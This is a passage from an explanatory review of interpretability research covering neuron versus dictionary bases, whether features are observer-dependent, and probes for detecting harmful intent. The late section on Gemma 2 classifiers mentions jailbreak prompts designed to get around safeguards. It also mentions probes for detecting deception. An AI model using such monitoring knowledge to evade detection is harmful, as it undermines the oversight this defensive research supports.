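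The choice of data also matters, because importance is measured on a particular set of texts. For the two Python lines, targeted decomposition of the four-layer model found 77 live subcomponents, while the full decomposition used at least 1,708 on the same inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that mechanisms that always occur together in the chosen texts can merge into one. Sparse coding has the same ambiguity, since it can't separate two features that always occur together.

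Decomposing weights has so far narrowed the uniqueness problem, and the remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of penalties, groups and data. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they value faithfulness above agreement between runs. If they are right, two runs that find different directions should still lead to the same predictions about the effects of removing or rewiring a mechanism. Swapping the completions for numpy and pandas is the kind of experiment that could test this, but the published comparisons between random starts cover only directions.

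## Whether individual neurons were already a good basis

Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, has also published the fullest argument for leaving MLP layers undecomposed. Neurons are already part of the network, so using them requires no choice of random seed or dictionary size, and together they reproduce the layer exactly. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed impossible to understand, but some of the evidence for this now looks doubtful.

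### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, Olah and others popularized it in a 2020 essay, which also showed a car detector feeding into several neurons that appeared to detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores the car feature across unrelated neurons so that later neurons can read it back.

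Individual neurons looked like a worse basis in language models. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap add that researchers also moved to dictionaries because concepts seemed to change form from layer to layer and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

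If a network represents unrelated features with the same neuron because it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, studying that neuron reveals little about what the network is doing. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features before interpreting them.

### A second look at the famous cases

Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread these cases, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese press report on his essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction.

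The earlier mistake arose partly because researchers relied on synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images even when the neuron was responding to a shape. The supposed dog neurons actually respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including dogs and cars. Cammarata also found that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car.

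He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly extends to related cases during training. In one of his examples, a neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

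Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model to see what a network does when it has too few neurons. All ten neurons were interpretable, but each responded to a wider range of features. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This may be a mild test, because the toy models of Elhage and colleagues used superposition only when features were rare, and curves are common in photographs. Rare facts in a language model would be a harder test.

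Cammarata attributes the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable, but when he looked at a model with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that InceptionV1's disorder was not caused by the model being too small.

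### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the incoming activation x:

```
activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)
```

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, so the first factor is close to zero unless x points along g. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two uses as separate poles.

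In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These shares depend on the activation threshold. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it counts as responding to more topics when the threshold is lower. The shares also depend on the software used. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise. For strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent.

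The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress on a single scale, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. The standard of "one main job with offshoots" is easier to meet than one that requires a description of everything a neuron does.

### Removing, predicting and simulating neurons

Tigges and colleagues used measurements instead of counting jobs. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

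To measure sparsity, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2.0 and a tenfold increase in training compute lowered loss by 0.2, this rise of 0.058 would make the model predict about as well as one trained with half the compute. That is a noticeable decline, but far smaller than the one from replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE, which was equivalent to a 90 percent reduction in training compute.

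The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes by circuit, meaning which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

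Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time.
- In simulation, a model used it to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the estimates in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The result was 73 percent of what any simulation could have repaired.
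- In synthesis, a model used it to write texts, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the estimates have to work inside the network. The 95 percent for detection was easier to reach because the comparison was with random text. A description that mentions Colorado is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but telling it from a passage about Utah would be a better test.

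A random direction is a useful baseline because it also has inputs that activate it most, and a language model may find a theme in them. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of computational roles. But the 95 and 73 percent figures are not margins over such a baseline, so by themselves they don't show how much better a neuron is than a random direction. This comparison matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that the latents of partly random SAEs were almost as easy to describe as those of trained SAEs.

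### How many neurons a token needs

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, rather than 7.8 percent, when this expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce the share kept to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

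inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which still needed about 286,000 neurons per token. That is about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, compared with the 100 or so latents that an SAE typically activates at one layer. The SAE's shorter list comes with a less accurate reconstruction, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But even if every neuron were easy to describe, an explanation with thousands of parts per layer would be hard to follow.

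The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

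### Small circuits made of neurons

A single task may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. Almost a year before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the nonprofit Transluce tested this on subject–verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations.

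A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average. For example, if the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, a model with every unit at its average has no preference, and the circuit preserves a preference of 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness applies the same formula with the circuit's units averaged and everything else left in place, so it should be close to 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures and were about as small as circuits built from SAE latents.

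Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE latents for two reasons. They often used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which has no special axes, instead of the hidden neurons, and this made circuits about 100 times larger. They also estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method, and with that method SAE latents had a small advantage even over hidden neurons. That advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues traced effects through a linearized copy of the model.

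Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and a small circuit for it does not show that each neuron in the circuit has only one meaning. But the result does remove one argument for dictionaries, which is that neuron circuits are necessarily too large to study.

OpenAI researchers have tried to produce such circuits by design. They trained weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues, 2025), in which most weights are zero. Each neuron can therefore interact with only a few others, which favors small circuits. This shows that training affects how readable a network's neurons are, but it is not evidence that neurons in ordinary networks are already readable.

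### Objections

The essay drew praise and sharp criticism. *The Information* reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex found the essay valuable but worried that readers were greatly overestimating the state of the field.

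One criticism is that it is unclear what counts as one job for a neuron. A comment alongside StefanHex's points out that people accept "V shapes" as a single concept but count "cat faces and car fronts" as two, although the network may not make that distinction. The same problem arises when neurons are interpreted by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has one job if promoting a word counts as a job, but two if recalling a program and recalling a person count separately.

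The choice of texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the results would hold on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safeguards. Explanations would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs like these, where weak activations that hardly affect the average loss could matter more.

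Even perfectly readable neurons would leave the residual stream unexplained, because it has no neurons of its own. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons writing into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that this overlap creates connections between units that have no useful relationship, so two neurons can appear connected in the weights although they never work together on real text. They also still regard neurons as polysemantic.

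Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, where she thinks the interference would be too harmful. She also points out that VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if many mechanisms shared each neuron. That evidence comes from a single four-layer model.

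Shone and Dunlap's results make the residual stream look somewhat more manageable. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. However, attention also writes to the residual stream, so MLP neurons alone cannot account for everything in it.

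### What would follow for dictionaries

If neurons are an adequate basis for MLP layers, an SAE or transcoder trained there has to relearn units the network already has. That relearning would cause some of its failures, such as feature splitting and disagreement between runs. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata found that SAE latents in InceptionV1 responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although earlier researchers had reported that SAEs split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

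A good neuron basis could not explain every failure. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in residual-stream SAEs, where there was no neuron basis to relearn, and the sparsity objective produces the same error on artificial data. Dictionaries trained on MLPs allow a more direct test. If individual neurons were already a good basis, the latents closest to single neurons should recur across random seeds more often than equally active latents that combine several neurons. If the combined latents recurred just as often, the dictionary would probably be finding structure that individual neurons miss.

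## Whether features depend on who is looking

The number of jobs a neuron seems to have can depend on how people count them, as with Cammarata's Titanic neuron. Some researchers suspect that dictionaries have the same problem, and that a network has no single true list of features. This suspicion can mean four different things:

- The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size "subjective", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no single explanation of a network is the correct one.
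- Several equally good decompositions exist, even for one purpose. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, conclude that "many incompatible explanations can coexist".
- There is no fact about which features a network has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a similar claim about people's beliefs, where he thinks there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns".
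- There is no short description to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), write that complex systems "cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms".

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. For example, a street map and a subway map of the same city serve different purposes, but the city still has definite streets and stations. The dispute is also partly about what "feature" means, since *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features.

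### Whether features are simple concepts

In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that every direction stands for one concept a person can understand in isolation. He also doubts that a long enough catalog of such directions would describe the whole network. "Dog" seems simple, but it could also be a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have separate features for dogs and greyhounds.

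Some directions may make sense only through their role in a computation. For instance, a variable that counts the repetitions of an internal procedure corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Smith saw a milder case in a small Pythia model, where several latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammar circuit but seemed to have narrower roles when he looked at the texts that activated them most.

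A system can also behave as if it followed a rule or reason that it doesn't store anywhere. If a chess program chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep favored it, no single part of the program has to contain that reason. Smith, following Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit, and a catalog of directions would not include it.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright. But his arguments mainly show that a catalog could be incomplete or hard to read. A network could still have a definite set of directions that people can't name. A commenter raised this possibility, and Smith agreed that whether features are linear and whether people can interpret them are separate questions.

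### When a pattern is real

Dennett's account of patterns comes closer to saying that features depend on the observer. He imagines an image of 900 dots that form five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If noise reverses a quarter of the dots, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars still shorten the description and are still real.

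Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both predict a series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both can make money by betting on the next dot, and the better choice depends on how much they lose from mistakes and how much calculation each pattern takes. In a harder case, two accounts of someone's beliefs are about equally reliable but are wrong on different occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is right.

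The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett rejects the comparison because the rival accounts he has in mind sometimes make different predictions. He still calls his view a mild realism because a pattern must help people predict something to count as real. Astrology fails this test because people can't make money by betting on its patterns.

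### The shortest description at a chosen accuracy

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply much the same idea to SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. The sender names each active latent and gives its strength. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, this takes roughly:

```
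bits per token = L0 × (B + log₂ D)
```

The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen limit. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the SAE's error, which is about 7 percent of the variance.

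The criterion also counts against memorization. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but by the formula it would need about 2,000 bits per token. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

A small example shows how the answer depends on the error limit. Suppose each activation contains four of 50 broad concepts, each with its own direction of length 1. Every concept has ten varieties. Each variety adds a shift of length 0.3, and the ten shifts for a concept average to zero. Each occurrence also has a random shift of length 0.1, and all the directions and shifts in an activation are at right angles to one another. One dictionary has a latent for each of the 50 concepts, and the other has a latent for each of the 500 varieties. Encoding the strength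 of each active latent takes 7 bits.

| Dictionary | Bits per token | Error (share of squared length) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 latents | 4 × (7 + 5.6) = 50.6 | 0.10 / 1.10 = 9.1% |
| 500 latents | 4 × (7 + 9.0) = 63.9 | 0.01 / 1.10 = 0.9% |

Someone who can accept an error of 10 percent should use the small dictionary and would regard the other 450 latents as needless splitting, but someone who needs an error below 5 percent has to use the large one and would say the small one is missing features.

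The two dictionaries nevertheless reflect the same structure in the data. The large one uses 13.3 more bits, the number needed to specify one of ten varieties for each of four concepts. In this example, the best level of detail depends on the purpose, but the concepts and varieties are facts about the data. Real dictionaries are less tidy. The stitching experiments showed that small ones lack some information altogether and are not just coarser.

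Description length can also determine when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two yes-or-no properties each occur on 10 percent of tokens. Adding a latent for "both" always lowers L0, but if the properties are independent, it lengthens the code from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If they occur together on 9 percent of tokens, the extra latent shortens the code from 0.94 to 0.60 bits per token.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

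*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes this kind of reasoning. Researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure error. Once they have chosen, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, although it may have several equally good solutions. The shortest description of the activations may also differ from the one the network uses, as Bushnaq and Chughtai argued about dictionaries in general.

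### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for multiple solutions in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit, or part of the network that might compute XOR alone, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input.

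They next looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when they changed the neurons' activations. Two of the 56 possible algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways.

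As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the data can rule out few explanations, and some of the circuits may differ by a single connection. The number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained the same network on more tasks, up to four. A language model performs far more tasks, but it also has far more parts that could be combined into explanations.

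Some evidence suggests that the ambiguity persists in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that when a network uses superposition, very different circuits can produce nearly the same output because there are so many possible circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that different groups of neurons can be sufficient for the same answer in real models. Such alternatives are less common when the model is confident.

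### What narrows the choice

Uniqueness theorems show that if activations are sparse sums that meet certain conditions, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity can reproduce them exactly. Peng and colleagues extend this result in their atomic theory, and in their tests many latents matched across different mixtures of training texts.

Runs can also disagree when there is one correct answer. On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that dictionaries could depend more on the random start when k was higher than the true number of active features.

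Interventions can rule out explanations that fit the network's ordinary behavior. Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no value along two pathways and answers yes if either value is yes. Each pathway alone gives the right answers, so two equally simple circuits seem to explain the network. But if both values are yes and a researcher switches one to no, the network still answers yes. An explanation that includes only the switched pathway wrongly predicts no. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that, where a perfect explanation exists, requiring explanations to account for more interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

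Interventions alone are not enough, though. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network's activations. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed 100 percent of the intervention tests for the task about Mary and John, which these models cannot perform. Interventions can therefore rule out explanations only if we also restrict how networks are assumed to store information. The usual restriction is linearity, but whether networks store information linearly is itself disputed.

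Some explanations that look different may also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying an earlier token, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the other. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

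This result may not hold for other circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different reasonable choices of analysis produce different circuits, which are not interchangeable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that unstable circuits do not prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of the instability may come from limited data.

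### Whether a short description exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for simple mechanisms fails for a different reason. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model could have been much smaller. Compression also tends to remove rare cases, where the most serious risks may arise. They recommend studying patterns in the activity of many neurons instead.

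This is a good argument against describing a whole model in one paragraph, but dictionaries aren't meant to do that. A dictionary can have millions of entries while each token uses only a hundred, much as a short sentence uses only a few words from a large vocabulary. The lack of a short summary also wouldn't show that features depend on the observer, since air consists of molecules whether or not forecasters track them.

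The point about rare cases is stronger because dictionaries learn common features first, so rare ones are the most likely to be missing. An explanation that works on typical text could therefore fail on an unusual request, which is where a safety researcher may need it most.

Many sciences choose their level of description to suit the question. Engineers, for example, use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. Dennett cites a bird that hunts individual insects and an anteater that treats an area full of ants as a single food source, though the insects are real in both cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test.

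### Predictions and possible tests

If immature methods cause the failures, dictionaries trained with different good objectives should become more alike as the methods improve. If features depend on the observer, equally accurate dictionaries should keep differing, and the best one should change with the task. There is some evidence that the best dictionary changes with the task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best L0 was higher for detecting labeled concepts than for first letters. This supports choosing sparsity separately for each purpose, but absorption could make the first-letter results misleading.

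Many latents persist across dictionary sizes and training data, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view that features depend on the observer. Agreement between methods with different objectives would be more convincing than agreement between random seeds.

A more direct test would take two equally accurate dictionaries with different latents and use each to predict the effects of new interventions on the network. If one consistently predicted better, that would be evidence for it over the other. If both always made the same predictions, they would differ only in notation, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett's harder case would require each to predict the effects of some interventions better than the other, with no way to combine them into a better account.

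Bayat Makou and colleagues made a related comparison for circuits but did not study features inside components. For dictionaries, the closest evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents often lie in the same subspace in every run. Hu and colleagues cite this as a case where a higher level of description is more stable than its individual parts. If interventions on the whole subspace had the same effects whichever latents a run found, the choice of latents would be a matter of convention, but the subspace would still be a fact about the network.

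## Practical tests and the laboratories' change of course

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by what it helps them do. If an SAE's latents match the features a network uses, they should be useful for tasks such as detecting dangerous requests or changing a model's behavior. Around 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools on such tasks, and the simpler tools usually did better. Google DeepMind then gave SAE research lower priority, and in 2026 Anthropic moved away from trying to completely decompose models. Both laboratories acted mainly for reasons of usefulness, cost and urgency, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether networks have sparse features.

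### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an experiment with the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. They used the model's activations to classify whether the user was asking for something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, had caused the model to comply.

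The main question was how well classifiers handle prompts unlike their training data. That data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The test prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that the classifiers had not seen. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 more from the same sources, and 3,850 from the other collections.

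The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe gives a weight to every dimension of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, should have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger and violence, which should carry over to new prompts.

The linear probe was nearly perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE latents failed to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The gap was not always large, though. SAE probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, and so did the best single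 latent in some of the improved SAEs.

### Attempts to repair the result

The team suspected that its SAEs were trained on the wrong data. The public Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data alone, and also trained the existing SAEs further on chat data. The two approaches worked about equally well, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data.

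The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which helps to show where the information was lost. This probe can draw on every latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its errors. It scored 0.002 below the ordinary probe on new prompts from familiar sources and 0.048 below it on prompts from unfamiliar sources. Further training on chat data narrowed the 0.048 gap only to 0.039.

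Some of the information that makes detection reliable was therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This result bears more directly on network structure than any other in the post, but the reconstruction error, like others, could come from an inadequate dictionary or from dense or curved structure.

Smith and colleagues could not settle the question either. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The concepts may exist, but the SAEs may have learned them badly or missed some. Or the SAEs may have latents for both the real concepts and accidental differences between the data sets, and nothing makes a sparse probe favor the real concepts. The team guessed that several of these causes contributed.

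The team had more success removing dense latents, which often seemed hard to interpret. The usual L0 penalty treats one latent firing on 20 percent of tokens the same as 20 latents firing on 1 percent each. The researchers added a term based on the square of each latent's firing rate, which is 0.04 for the single latent and 0.002 in total for the 20. The dense latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. The resulting dictionary may not be more accurate, though, since Sun and colleagues traced such latents to the activations themselves.

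### The decision and its reasons

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment and exploring other directions". They said that SAEs would remain one of their tools, that other people should still work on them, and that they might return to this research if someone made real progress on its core problems. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

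They based the decision on the harmful-intent experiment, which they called disheartening but not enough by itself, along with negative results from other groups, defects such as absorption, and the small number of convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple alternatives. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already begun to change his mind. He has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

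The decision adds little to the evidence on whether networks have sparse features, because the team only had to conclude that SAEs were unlikely to be useful soon, whatever the cause. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether a model has a set of "true concepts" at all, and that fundamental problems are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

### Results from other groups

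Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide variety of data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely outperformed the ordinary ones, and did so mostly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there was little training data. They did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent. Farrell and colleagues had poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget particular knowledge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

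An Anthropic team that included Bricken found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Its classifier used the highest value each latent reached in a prompt, so it could respond to a dangerous passage wherever it appeared. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach did not consistently beat probes that use attention to combine information from all the tokens. The advantage may have come from using the whole prompt, which doesn't require a dictionary.

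*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for steering models and concluded that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* later disputed this. The ranking is therefore unsettled, and it may depend on how researchers choose and use the latents.

### What losing to a probe implies

From these results, one could make the simple argument that sparse features are not real, because classifiers built from latents do worse than a linear probe, and they should do at least as well if the latents matched the features a network uses.

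One problem is that the two methods start with different information. A linear probe uses thousands of labeled examples to choose a direction for the concept in question. An SAE chooses its directions without labels, and it has to reconstruct the whole activation. The labels help only later, when researchers pick from the latents the SAE has already learned.

Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparse probe could do worse than a linear probe. Suppose a prompt's harmfulness is the sum of 100 equally important, independent features stored at right angles to one another, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. A linear probe can find the one direction that adds up all 100. A sparse probe with k latents can add up only k of them, so its score has a correlation of √(k/100) with the true harmfulness, which is 0.10 for one latent and 0.45 for 20.

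Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection in the comments on DeepMind's post. He argued that sparse probes might not generalize much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts. He thought the experiment had tested a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would have people decide which latents a classifier may use, based on what the latents mean.

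Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the probes. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad. But if harmful intent isn't a basic concept for the model, the dictionary may be correct. Marks's objection does not explain why the probe trained on reconstructions also lost performance, even though that probe could use every latent.

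Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models without using labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are certainly part of the network, so a unit can be real and still do worse than such a classifier.

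A win for sparse dictionaries on a practical test would not prove much either, because some of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries came fairly close to trained ones when classifiers could use only one latent.

The linear probe's success is stronger evidence about the network. One direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which counts against the idea that the network stores harmful intent only in a form that linear methods can't read. The result doesn't show that the network uses this direction or that the concept lies along a single line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents character count along a curve.

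### Finding concepts that nobody has labeled

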